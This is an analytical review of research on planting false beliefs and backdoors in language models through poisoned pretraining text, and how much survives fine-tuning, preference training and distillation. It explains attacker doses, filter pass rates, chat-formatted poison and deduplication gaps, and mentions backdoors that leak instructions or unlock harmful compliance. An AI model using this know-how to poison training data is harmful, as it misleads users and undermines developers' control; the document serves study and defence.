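# Persistence of planted pretraining beliefs through post-training and distillation

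## Planted beliefs and the training stages they pass through

A planted belief is a factual claim or a preference that an outsider has put into a language model through its training text. For example, anyone can post the false claim that Texas is smaller than California on a web page or in the comments under a news article, and a person with some software can post it on thousands of pages. Most research on data poisoning (deliberate tampering with training text) has dealt with hidden behaviours that a secret phrase triggers. Since 2024, several groups have also studied plain false claims, which need no such phrase.

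Suppose an attacker gets the false claim that California is larger than Texas into the web text that a developer collects for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. The resulting model may then lean towards "California" when somebody asks which state is larger. The developer next turns this raw model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. Few of these will concern the size of American states, so the lean may remain. Preference training then pushes the model towards the better of two answers, though perhaps never on this question. Later the assistant writes or rewrites text for the next model's training, and some of this synthetic data may repeat the error. If another company trains a cheaper model, a student, to imitate the assistant, the student may also name the wrong state, even though it was not trained on the attacker's pages. *Persistent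 Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer in which a poisoned model still gives California the larger area after fine-tuning and preference training.

### Who writes the text at each stage

In pretraining, a model is trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer chooses the sources and filters, but strangers wrote the text. The model learns to give a high probability to whatever token came next, whether or not the sentence is true, so it learns from false sentences in the same way as true ones. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant.

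Post-training is all the training that turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Zhang and colleagues used a public collection of assistant conversations for this, plus the preferred answers from a safety dataset, some of which they had to remove because they were unsafe. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this straight from the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which ones training encourages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes pipelines that combine all of these and have become steadily more elaborate.

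Most companies do not publish what data they use in each stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on openly documented data, lists web text, mathematics and code for pretraining, and an existing set of preference pairs for DPO. The pretraining data also includes a collection in the style of fine-tuning data. The stages are therefore less distinct than their definitions suggest, and a developer may already be teaching question-and-answer habits during pretraining.

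Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from answers sampled from the teacher (sequence distillation) or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token (logit distillation). If the teacher gives the correct answer, "Texas", a probability of 60% and the planted answer, "California", 35%, a single sampled answer will usually be correct, but the full probabilities include the 35% for "California". In both cases, the student's developer chooses the prompts and can read the answers, but may know nothing about the text the teacher learned from.

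Pretraining text is the hardest training data to vet, partly because there is so much of it. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, only about 5% of the corpus they drew on. Reading that fraction nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than five centuries. Post-training sets are far smaller, and developers often check them by hand, so an attacker without inside access would start with the web.

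Automatic filters can miss planted claims. They score whole documents for spam, repetition, foreign-language text and poor writing, and a single false sentence in decent English has none of these marks. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated false comments on real web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open training corpus. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got through. They estimate that an attempt to place a comment on a random page would end up in the training data 0.13% of the time. That share of the documents in a web crawl is not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the corpus they studied. The estimate rests on one filtering pipeline and on simulation, since they posted nothing on live sites.

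Some people are already producing slanted text in bulk. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes more than three million articles a year. The organisation coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false narratives online to influence what chatbots write. Nobody knows how many of these articles end up in training corpora. If a developer later finds them in its corpus, it may have to pretrain again from scratch to remove their effect.

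### Beliefs and backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues planted three, each in a separate model: writing gibberish, repeating the model's confidential instructions, and complying with harmful requests. Their belief attack had no trigger. It taught models to favour one product over a rival, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for any user who asked. A planted belief can therefore reach users who don't suspect anything, not only those who know a trigger, but anyone who checks the fact can discover it.

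It is tempting to carry results over from backdoors, because there are more of them. There are good reasons not to.

A backdoor trigger is usually a string that clean text hardly ever contains, so the model learns about it only from the attacker's documents. A planted claim about the area of Texas, by contrast, has to compete with all the correct statements. Ordinary example answers in post-training may touch on the topic of a belief, or at least train a habit of accuracy, but they will almost never contain the trigger. These differences suggest that backdoors last longer than beliefs, although the backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive post-training in Zhang and colleagues' models, presumably because safety training works on exactly that behaviour. In Graf and colleagues' test, having another model rewrite the training text destroyed most triggers but left most belief claims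 in place.

The doses for backdoors and planted beliefs are not interchangeable either. Researchers usually state them as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that the attacker wrote. Zhang and colleagues report that poisoning survived post-training at a rate of only 0.001%, but they tested rates below 0.1% only for the gibberish backdoor. The much-cited finding that 250 documents suffice, whatever the size of the model, is also about backdoors, so it does not show how many pages it would take to make a model believe that Texas is smaller than it is. Graf and colleagues use that finding to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach, although their own training experiments plant beliefs.

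A slanted answer from a chatbot does not by itself show a planted belief, because many assistants search the web before they answer. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An assistant built on a model with no planted beliefs could therefore produce the same figures.

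### How to measure what a model "believes"

"Belief" here is shorthand for a preference between two answers. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define it as a difference of log-likelihoods:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The log-probability difference is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when it gives it a lower one. Say the prompt is "Of Texas and California, the larger state is". A clean model gives "Texas" a probability of 0.60 and "California" 0.15. With natural logarithms, the difference is log(0.60/0.15) = log 4, or about +1.39. A poisoned model gives 0.20 and 0.40, so the difference is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the false answer is now the more probable one.

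Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens puts longer answers at a disadvantage. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a total probability of 0.25 and ranks below a one-token answer at 0.4. Averaging the log-probabilities per token would rank the two-token answer higher. Churina and colleagues use the sum. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, use the average for their direct questions. Graf and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by comparing two sentences that are identical except that the two names are swapped.

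The difference can also shrink greatly without changing sign. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on false capitals, it still gave the right answer for some facts. For those facts, the true answer's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. A test that records only which answer is ahead would count these facts as unaffected.

The log-likelihood test compares only two answers, but a model writing freely can say anything. Suppose it gives the true answer, "Texas", a probability of 0.02, the planted answer, "California", 0.01, and other text the remaining 0.97. The test would show a preference for the truth, even though users would rarely see either answer. When Churina and colleagues sorted free answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous, 25 to 35% were typically ambiguous.

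The two measures can also contradict each other. Tian and Rizoiu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false capitals for twelve countries. It gave 6 false answers when asked for just the city and 11 when asked for one factual sentence. In 10 of those 17 cases, the model had scored the true capital higher on the same prompt. One likely reason is that the model writes token by token, so it may start a sentence with wording that resembles the planted text, which makes the false name the natural continuation. They found no case, in any of three model families, where a model scored the false capital higher but stated the true one. The log-likelihood test may therefore understate how often a poisoned model misinforms people, though this rests on one training run per model.

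Post-training can widen or narrow the gap between a model's answers and what it has stored, without changing what is stored. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models' answers with the results of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Two base models labeled almost every negated statement "False", although the probes could separate the true ones from the false ones nearly perfectly. Fine-tuning corrected the answers, while the probe results stayed the same. For statements about assorted facts, which are closer to the Texas case, post-training mostly changed the answers very little. Still, a better answer after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the underlying belief has changed.

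Other researchers use a wider range of tests, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests false facts in a 14-billion-parameter model with open questions, multiple choice, word association and pressure over several turns. Tian and Rizoiu also tested decisions. They had eight models answer yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a country's capital. In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time, but the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models with matched truthful training.

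### Belief shift and retention

Belief shift is how much more often a poisoned model prefers the planted answer than a clean model of the same size does, in percentage points. Retention is the belief shift after post-training divided by the belief shift in the base model.

On a test of 100 questions, for example, the clean base model might prefer the planted answer on 30 and the poisoned base model on 50, a shift of 20 points. If the clean model prefers it on 25 after fine-tuning and the poisoned model on 30, the shift is now 5 points and retention is 5/20, or 25%. Someone who looked only at the poisoned model would see a fall from 50 to 30 and might conclude that 60% of the poison remained. Fine-tuning also changes the clean model's answers, and subtracting the clean model's score corrects for that change.

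These figures are close to real ones. In Graf and colleagues' 260-million-parameter models, a poison rate of 0.1% raised the preference for the planted brand from 53.3% to 73.0% before fine-tuning, and from 54.8% to 59.7% after it. The increase shrank from 19.7 to 4.9 percentage points, so retention is again about 25%.

The ratio is unreliable when the base shift is small. At the lowest poison rate, the smallest model's shift fell from 3.0 points before fine-tuning to 1.8 after. That is 60% retention, but a change of one point either way in the later figure would make it 27% or 93%. Retention also doesn't measure absolute harm, since a quarter of a large shift can mislead more people than all of a small one. It is a stricter standard than persistence as Zhang and colleagues use the word, which requires only some measurable effect after post-training. They give no systematic figures for their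 base models, so nobody can compute retention from their experiment. Graf and colleagues give these figures but stop after supervised fine-tuning.

Outsiders cannot calculate either number for a commercial assistant, because they have no clean twin to compare it with. They can see only its answers and perhaps those of its competitors. That leaves three questions about the Texas claim. How much of it survives after a developer turns the model into an assistant? Does it pass to another model, through synthetic data or through imitation of a teacher? And if five assistants from five companies all say that California is larger, did each learn this separately, or did they share a corpus or a teacher upstream, so that five answers count for little more than one? No published experiment seems to follow a single belief through every stage. The evidence comes from studies of individual stages, in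 models of very different sizes, and these studies often approximate pretraining by further training a finished model.

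## How a repeated false claim becomes a model's belief

During pretraining, a model's weights change a little after each batch of text, in the direction that makes that text more probable. An attacker can't alter this rule but can change how often the training text has "California" after a question about which state is larger.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "Of Texas and California, the larger state is". Eighty end with "Texas" and twenty with "California". If the model gives "Texas" a probability of $p$ and "California" the rest, its total loss on these sentences (the quantity that training reduces) is

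$$L(p) = -80\log p - 20\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.8$. In general, $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false sentences lead to

$$p = \frac{n_T}{n_T+n_F}, \qquad \Delta LL = \log\frac{n_T}{n_F}$$

With 80 and 20, the difference is log 4, or +1.39. The false answer becomes more likely than the true one only if the false sentences outnumber the true ones.

Training gets there through many small updates. If "California" currently has a probability of $q$, one false sentence raises its score in proportion to $1-q$, and one true sentence lowers it in proportion to $q$. At $q = 0.2$, twenty false sentences raise the score by 20 × 0.8 = 16 and eighty true ones lower it by 80 × 0.2 = 16, so it does not change. When $q$ is close to zero, a true sentence has almost no effect because the model already predicted it, while a false one raises the score by nearly the maximum amount. The first repetitions of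 a false claim therefore have the most effect.

### What the counting leaves out

Frequency matters a great deal, even though real corpora seldom repeat one sentence and real models learn frequencies imperfectly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in a corpus with how well a model recalls them at six points in its training. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relationship appeared early and grew stronger. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) predicts that conflicting answers in a corpus will share the probability, as in the calculation above.

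True statements fit together, which might give them an advantage beyond their frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

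A model of 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs when the errors were random, and in 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters stayed within a percentage point of 50% on the consistent rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct solution was preferred in 55.6% of those pairs, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

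This matters for planted beliefs because honest mistakes tend to differ from one another. If twenty pages give the correct area of Texas and twenty others each give a different wrong figure, the correct figure is twenty times as common as any other. But if one person wrote all twenty wrong pages, they probably give the same figure, which is then as common as the correct one. Krestnikov found a similar lack of filtering on Wikipedia paragraphs with a consistent substitution (every "France" became "Japan"), though with a cruder measurement. Nobody has run this test on a web-scale corpus, where a false claim about Texas would also contradict maps, lists and much other text.

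Style also affects which claims a model adopts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that pretrained models learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text and tend to adopt its claims when texts conflict. The effect was clearer in larger models. The paper's explanation is that models favour features that usually accompany claims supported by most of the data. A sloppy comment may therefore influence a model less than an encyclopedia entry, though an attacker can also write formal, correctly spelled text.

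Variety of wording seems to matter most for implausible claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by fine-tuning finished models on generated documents. It then reduced the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Far fewer distinct documents worked equally well for plausible facts, but for one very implausible fact, using 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 distinct ones reduced the model's agreement with the fact on open questions from 80% to 50%.

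### Varying the share of false statements

Churina and colleagues directly varied the competition between true and false statements. They gave Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters continual pretraining, which is further pretraining on new text that a developer might use to keep a model up to date. They paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah for the fastest animal, or a ball instead of a puck for what hockey players hit. They wrote the statements in several styles, including social media posts, news and academic prose. The training runs used 52 such facts and lasted about 12,000 steps.

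| False share of the statements | Free answers with the planted claim, all sizes | Final-layer score, true minus false, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The highest flip rate was about 64%, in the 7B model, so model size did not protect against flips here. The paper's abstract reports flip rates over 55% across the whole range from 50 to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and above.

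Once ambiguous answers are excluded, the rate of planted answers is surprisingly close to the false share. At a 10% false share, the 3B model gave the planted answer 8% of the time and the correct one 64%, and the rest was ambiguous. The planted answer therefore makes up 8 of the 72 percentage points that remain, or 11%. At a 50% share, the same adjustment gives between 36% and 51%. The models had learned the correct answers in their original pretraining, but this seems to have given those answers only a modest advantage by the end. The rates include errors that a clean model would also make, so they don't measure how much the poisoning shifted the models' beliefs. Even before the poisoning, one model answered "no" when asked whether hockey players hit a puck.

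The 10% is the false claims' share of statements about the tested facts, since the training text contained nothing else. In a web corpus, this share can be high even when the poison rate, the false claims' share of all text, is tiny. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a statement about the relative size of Texas and California. An attacker who added an equal amount of false statements would reach a 50% share on that question with a poison rate of about 0.0001%.

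Each training step covered at most 1,024 tokens, so a run of 12,000 steps covered at most about 12 million. At a 10% false share, roughly 1.2 million of these were false, or 24,000 for each fact. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the same 1.2 million would be a poison rate of 0.0012%. They would probably have less effect there, because they would be spread among unrelated text that keeps changing the weights, and the corpus would contain true statements of its own.

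Such narrow training damages a model in other ways. After longer training, models often kept the planted answer but could no longer explain it. When the 7B model had to justify its claim that 5 × 6 = 25, it repeated the equation ten times. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the 3B models lost an average of 12 to 16 percentage points. The narrowness of the corpus may explain most of the damage, because a control model trained in the same way on true text lost about 15 to 17 points by the later checkpoints, if both sets of figures use the same scale. Churina and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the false statements.

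Earlier in training, the explanations were fluent. A 7B model wrote that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. This is weak evidence that the model had connected the claim to the rest of what it knew about chemistry, because the prompt had supplied the false answer and asked for reasons, and language models often rationalise whatever a prompt contains. The models also gave fewer correct answers to Russian versions of the questions, which is better evidence that they had learned more than a string of English words. However, their Russian answers more often became ambiguous than matched the planted claim.

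### Abrupt flips

Beliefs appeared to change abruptly. Churina and colleagues saved the models at intervals and found that their preferences stayed stable for long stretches, then moved rapidly to the false answer. When the corpus contained only false statements, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. They equate this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but their batch settings imply about a million. They suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a threshold.

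The counting method may explain part of this. Suppose the log-probability difference for Texas starts at +1.4 and falls by 0.2 every 100 steps. A record of only which answer is ahead would show "Texas" through step 600 and "California" from step 800 onwards, even though the decline was steady. If many facts start with similar leads, their flips will also cluster.

### Where in the network the answer changes

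A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last hidden state determines the next token. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state to estimate which answer would rank highest if processing stopped there.

In the 3B model, which has 36 layers, the false answers mostly overtook the true ones near the final layers. For the cheetah question, the poisoned model still scored "cheetah" above "tiger" up to about layer 26. That lead then collapsed, and in the last layer "tiger" was ahead by 11.5 units. In an early checkpoint of the same model, "cheetah" was ahead by 4.5 units in the last layer. Some facts flipped much earlier. For example, "okapi" had already overtaken "zebra" by layer 9.

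The averages are weak evidence that the true answer survives in the middle of the network and only the last layers suppress it. Over all 52 facts, the middle layers averaged close to zero even at the earliest checkpoint, so they showed no clear preference for the truth to begin with. The logit lens also applies an output step trained for the last layer to the states of earlier layers.

Activation patching changes part of a model's computation and measures the effect on its answer. Churina and colleagues ran the same prompt through a clean and a poisoned model, then replaced the poisoned model's hidden state at the end of the prompt with the clean model's at one layer. They counted a belief as restored if the patched model then preferred the true answer at least as much as the false one. In the best case, patching restored 56.8% of the beliefs. The most effective layers were 19 to 24 in the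 0.5B model and 29 to 36 in the 3B model. Patching three neighbouring layers at once did not consistently work better than patching the best single layer. Patching helped less when the poisoned model preferred the false answer more strongly.

The late location is partly a result of the method. Close to the output, the hidden state at the end of the prompt already contains most of the next-token prediction, so patching it into the poisoned model largely copies over the clean model's answer. A successful patch in those layers therefore doesn't prove that they store the false fact. Switching off individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) also pointed to late layers in the 3B model, but in the 0.5B model some influential heads were in early layers, including the first. Patching can't serve as a repair for a real assistant because it requires a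 clean version of the same model, and anyone who had one could use it instead.

### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Churina and colleagues put the false statements straight into the training data. An outsider's text first has to get through a developer's collection and filtering. For a comment on a random web page, the 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues estimate is a product of three proportions:

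$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. Of the simulated comments on such pages, 71.9% remained after software reduced the page to plain text, and 5.5% passed the filters. The planted text explains little of the loss at the filters, since pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time.

The 0.13% refers to documents, and the attacker writes only a small part of each. An average simulated comment had 37.5 words. If the average page has 750 words, which is an assumption, the comment makes up 5% of it:

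$$0.13\% \times \frac{37.5}{750} \approx 0.007\%$$

With pages of 1,500 words, the figure would be half as large. To write even 0.007% of the words, an attacker would have to make an attempt on every page in the crawl. An attacker who tried one page in a thousand would have written about 0.000007%.

The 0.13% understates the poisoned share of the final corpus, because it is a share of the pages before filtering, and the filters also remove most clean pages. If pages without comments pass the filters about as rarely as pages with them, poisoned documents would make up about 2.4% of the remaining documents (0.034 × 0.719), and planted words about 0.12% of the remaining text, again assuming an attempt on every page. The comparison with Wikipedia is also loose, since Wikipedia's 0.067% is its share of a finished corpus.

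### Whether a fixed number of documents is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that one kind of backdoor attack does not become harder as the training corpus grows, as it would if it needed a fixed proportion of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and they trained three models for every combination of settings.

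The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success of a backdoor that switched the output from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

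The counting argument suggests why the number of repetitions an attacker needs stays constant as the corpus grows. Clean data contains no true sentences about the trigger, so $n_T$ is 0 and $n_F/(n_T+n_F)$ stays at 1 however large the corpus is. The attacker still needs enough repetitions for the model to learn the pattern, but adding clean data does little to dilute it.

A well-documented fact is different because true statements of it also become more numerous as the corpus grows. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 1,000 statements that Texas is larger, and an attacker adds 250 false ones, which make up 20% of the total. A corpus of 200 billion tokens from the same kinds of sources would have about 20,000 true statements, and the same 250 false ones would make up 1.2%. If models roughly match these frequencies, the attacker has to add more false statements as the corpus grows.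 No published study seems to have repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment with a factual belief, so this remains a prediction.

The closest evidence concerns brand preferences, where a clean model has little preference either way. Calculating from Graf and colleagues' poison rates, I estimate that 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted a 65-million-parameter model's preference by 9.5 percentage points before fine-tuning, and 280,000 shifted a 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1. The effects were similar even though the larger model had eleven times as many parameters and had trained on eleven times as much text. A second pair fits this pattern less well, with 600,000 tokens shifting a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points and 520,000 shifting a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. These results suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text when little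 true text contradicts it. Graf and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

When Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the attacker's target, they also in effect assume that a short comment teaches a model as much as a document more than thirty times as long. The documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would come to only 12,500. The results of Graf and colleagues suggest that this assumption is wrong, at least for beliefs, because their smallest dose, about 26,000 poisoned tokens, moved the 65-million-parameter model by just 3 points.

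*Believe It or Not* found that false facts typically began to take hold in finished models after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 generated documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used 10,000 documents for each false fact they implanted this way. These counts exceed 250, but they aren't estimates of what a web attacker would need, because the models had already learned the truth and the researchers then trained them on the false documents without competition from a web corpus.

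No single number is likely to hold for all beliefs, or even for all backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. However, it studied gibberish and language switching, and measured how much they hurt the prediction of clean text. For beliefs, the supply of true statements also matters, and it varies widely between topics. Thousands of pages give the size of Texas, but only a dozen may describe a small company or a local politician, so a small number of false pages could outnumber them.

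## Experiments on survival through fine-tuning and preference training

Suppose enough false pages have reached the corpus to make the base model lean towards California. To measure how much of that lean survives post-training, researchers need a separate pretraining run for each combination of model size and poison dose, plus a clean model of each size. Few groups have done this, and none with a model close to the size of a commercial assistant. Zhang and colleagues did it first and found that planted beliefs survive both fine-tuning and preference training. Graf and colleagues later tried a similar attack on smaller models, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

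### Beliefs after fine-tuning and DPO

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the code of OLMo, an open-source model family. In the poisoned corpora, 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens (100 million) were the attacker's text, placed at random positions.

The planted beliefs were 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers being better than Epson printers, and 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. Forty of them went into the corpus as short dialogues in which the assistant gives the planted answer, and the researchers kept the other ten for testing. An outsider can't know how a developer will mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so the dialogues used the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched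 the format used in the later fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on conversations from OpenAssistant and safety answers from HH-RLHF, then DPO on the same two datasets. To test a belief, they gave the model a held-out question and two ready-made answers, for example that HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson and the reverse. The attack succeeded if the model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the other.

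The poisoned models preferred the planted answers more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts, and the effect persisted after DPO. Its size is hard to tell because Zhang and colleagues show the belief shifts only in charts, without printed values. The axis ends at 25 percentage points, so the shifts were presumably smaller than that, but some were probably well above one or two points. For the base models, they print only a few sample outputs. They don't discuss whether DPO weakened the beliefs beyond what fine-tuning had done.

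The printed answer about Texas comes from the 7-billion-parameter model. It gives Texas an area of 121,500 square miles and California 126,500. Both figures are far too low, and the one for Texas is less than half the true area. The model made up numbers to fit the planted claim, which goes beyond picking the planted sentence from a pair. But the researchers chose to print this one example, and they did not measure how often free answers contained the claim.

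These models had also learned less than a finished model would have. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the official OLMo model of that size, which trained on about twenty times as much text. A model that has barely learned which mountain is taller is easy to train to accept a false claim about it. Zhang and colleagues consider the gap small enough for their models to be reasonable approximations. That seems fair for the product comparisons, which often have no right answer to learn, but more doubtful for the factual ones.

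Two of the three backdoors also persisted, and the one that made models output gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. The third, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues said that safety training had overwritten it. They withdrew this explanation in the version published in 2025, because the models had never reliably learned the behaviour. Even before safety training, the models could not answer harmful requests coherently, so this failure is not evidence that post-training removes what an attacker has planted.

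Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the pretraining data, based on an earlier estimate that someone could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so the attacker would control up to about 0.27% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share is far smaller in the newer corpus that Graf and colleagues examined, where the same attack would reach only about 0.004% if Wikipedia's share of the tokens is similar to its share of the documents. Their lower doses are therefore probably closer to what an attacker could manage.

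### How much of a brand preference survives

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They used three of the product comparisons from the earlier experiment and taught each poisoned model one preference: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each comparison, they wrote 60 question-answer pairs by hand, put 40 into the corpus and tested on the other 20. An appendix mentions 20 variants per comparison instead of 60, so the test questions may resemble the training examples more than the main text suggests. They then did supervised fine-tuning on the chat and safety parts of Dolci, a dataset made for the OLMo 3 models, but no preference training.

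The table gives the belief shift in percentage points before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the three comparisons, with retention in brackets.

| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150M | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260M | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
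| 709M | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3B | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

At the highest dose, pretraining moved models of every size by about 20 points. Fine-tuning then left 40% of the shift in the smallest model, 4% in the 709-million-parameter model and 14% in the largest. At the lowest dose, pretraining moved the largest model almost four times as far as the smallest, but the two were about equally biased after fine-tuning.

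In the larger models, the dose of poison had little effect on the shift that remained after fine-tuning. A hundredfold increase in the dose raised the final shift of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2.3 to 2.6 points, and in the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left the smallest shift. A low dose may be enough to create the small shift that survives, or that shift may be mostly noise.

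There is a serious possibility that noise explains some of the differences between models. Each score rests on 60 test questions, 20 for each comparison, so a single question can move it by up to 1.7 points, which is the whole difference between the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models at the highest dose. Graf and colleagues give no error ranges. Averaging over the three doses reduces the noise a little and gives final shifts of 4.9, 4.7, 4.0, 1.7 and 2.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The drop between 260 and 709 million parameters looks real, but the order of the two largest models is not meaningful.

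All fifteen final shifts in the table are positive, which suggests that some effect of the poisoning survived. But this is weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be, because the three poisoned models of each size are compared with the same clean model. If that clean model happened to score low on these questions, all three would look biased.

### The format of the poison and the format of the test

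The examples used for the table had the label "User" before the question and "Assistant" before the answer. A developer could filter out such text easily, so Graf and colleagues also tried the labels "Q" and "A", and no labels at all. At a poison rate of 0.1%, all three versions moved the base models by 17 to 21 points.

Fine-tuning affected the versions differently. Afterwards, the poison without labels left shifts of 9.0 and 7.7 points in the two smallest models, more than either labelled version did. In the two largest models it left almost no shift (0.1 and −0.3 points), while the "Q" and "A" version still left 2.8 and 2.2 points. An attacker who posted ordinary comments, without imitating a chat, would have had no measurable effect on the largest model in this test.

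But Graf and colleagues changed the test between the two stages. They asked each base model its questions in the same format as the poison it had trained on, and asked the fine-tuned models in a chat format. The retention figures therefore combine the effects of the change in weights and the change in question format. A model might still favour Citroën when it continues a plain forum post, but not when it answers a user in a chat window.

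Asking the fine-tuned model in the original format as well would easily separate the two, but Graf and colleagues do not report this test. The distinction may not matter to a chatbot's users, who see only the chat format. It matters a lot if the developer uses the model to rewrite web pages for the next corpus, because the prompt then contains plain text of the kind that taught the model its preference.

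### Forty examples, thousands of repetitions

A poison rate of 0.1% sounds small, but all of it went into 40 short examples. The largest model trained on 1.3 billion × 40 = 52 billion tokens, of which 52 million were poison. For each example, this comes to

$$\frac{1.3\times10^{9}\times 40\times 0.001}{40} = 1.3\times10^{6}\ \text{tokens}$$

The printed examples are around 40 words long, or roughly 55 tokens, so the largest model trained on each one about 24,000 times and the smallest about 1,200 times. At the lowest dose, these counts are about 240 and 12.

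A real corpus probably wouldn't contain the same comment 24,000 times, because developers remove duplicates. How much this would help depends on whether they compare whole documents or passages. If every example were its own document, removing identical documents would leave one copy of each, 40 in all, totaling 2,200 tokens or about 0.000004% of the corpus. But comments appear on pages that are otherwise different, so a filter that compares whole documents would not remove them. This is probably why such a filter made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation of how comments get into a corpus. A filter that looks for repeated passages inside documents would catch them.

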